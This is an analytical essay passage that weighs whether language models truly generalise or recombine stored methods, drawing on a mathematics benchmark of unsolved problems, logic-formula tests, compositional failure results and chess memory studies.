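In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark built on previously unsolved mathematical problems. An unsolved problem has no answer to store, so if a model solves one, and experts or a proof-checking program confirm the solution, the model cannot have looked it up in a table of answers. However, a problem on a list of open questions may already have a solution in an obscure paper, so someone has to search the literature before the result counts.

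A model that produces a new solution may still be recombining stored methods, for example by applying a known technique from one field to a question in another, where nobody had thought to try it. Much of human mathematics also works this way. Calling this process "lookup" is not very informative unless those who do so also identify combinations that a model can't make.

How the model reached the solution matters as well. Pleiss and colleagues count *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev and colleagues, 2025) among the results that point to genuine generalisation. In that work, a language model proposed programs, an automatic evaluator scored them, and the model built further proposals from the best ones. The system improved on the best known solutions to several problems. The evaluator deserves part of the credit because it can pick out a rare success from many failures.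 With such help, a model that mostly produced variations on stored methods might also make substantial progress.

Defenders of the lookup view also reply that problems that look new are often old ones in a different form. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 problems written as bare logical formulas. In over a dozen of 70 relevant cases, the model recognised that the formulas encoded a graph-colouring problem, in which connected points must get different colours. It could then draw on what its training data contained about graph colouring. Tests made of abstract symbols may therefore be less novel than they look.

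But the formulas did not mention graphs or colours, so the model had to work out the hidden structure before it could use what it had stored. The same paper describes this reconstruction as a hard act of reasoning in itself, distinct from retrieving memorised content. A distance measure that placed the formulas close to textbook graph colouring would also have to work out that structure, so most of the intelligence would be in the measure.

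Cunningham allows that a model can do a rare task if it can split the task into common ones, such as multiplying two numbers and naming the capital of Bolivia. But any calculation can be split into steps simple enough to be common. A shallow circuit can also compute a general rule instead of storing answers, as Nanda and colleagues' one-layer network for modular addition does. The third version of the claim is therefore compatible with almost any ability unless it limits how circuits combine.

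Some evidence suggests such a limit. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) tested whether models could design simple machines that accept some strings of symbols and reject others. The models succeeded when a rule concerned only the positions of symbols, as in familiar exercises, but failed when that rule was combined with one about their order. The models may have learned the parts without learning to combine them, or the combined problems may have been harder because they contained more constraints.

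Cunningham suggests that models fail at long tasks because a task with many parts is more likely to include a rare one. If each part has a 2% chance of being rare, a task with ten parts avoids rare ones 82% of the time, and a task with 100 parts only 13% of the time. But the figures would be the same if every part were common and the model had a 2% chance of making a mistake on each.

The comparison with people is the most testable part of the draft, but it has hardly been tested. People also rely on familiar patterns. In *Perception in chess* (1973), Chase and Simon found that a chess master could remember far more of a position from a real game than a beginner could, but lost nearly all of this advantage when the pieces stood on random squares. Pleiss and colleagues did not test human players, which they list as a limitation of their study. Asking people and models of similar strength at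 chess to play chmess, a variant of chess, would show whose play gets worse by more when the rules change.
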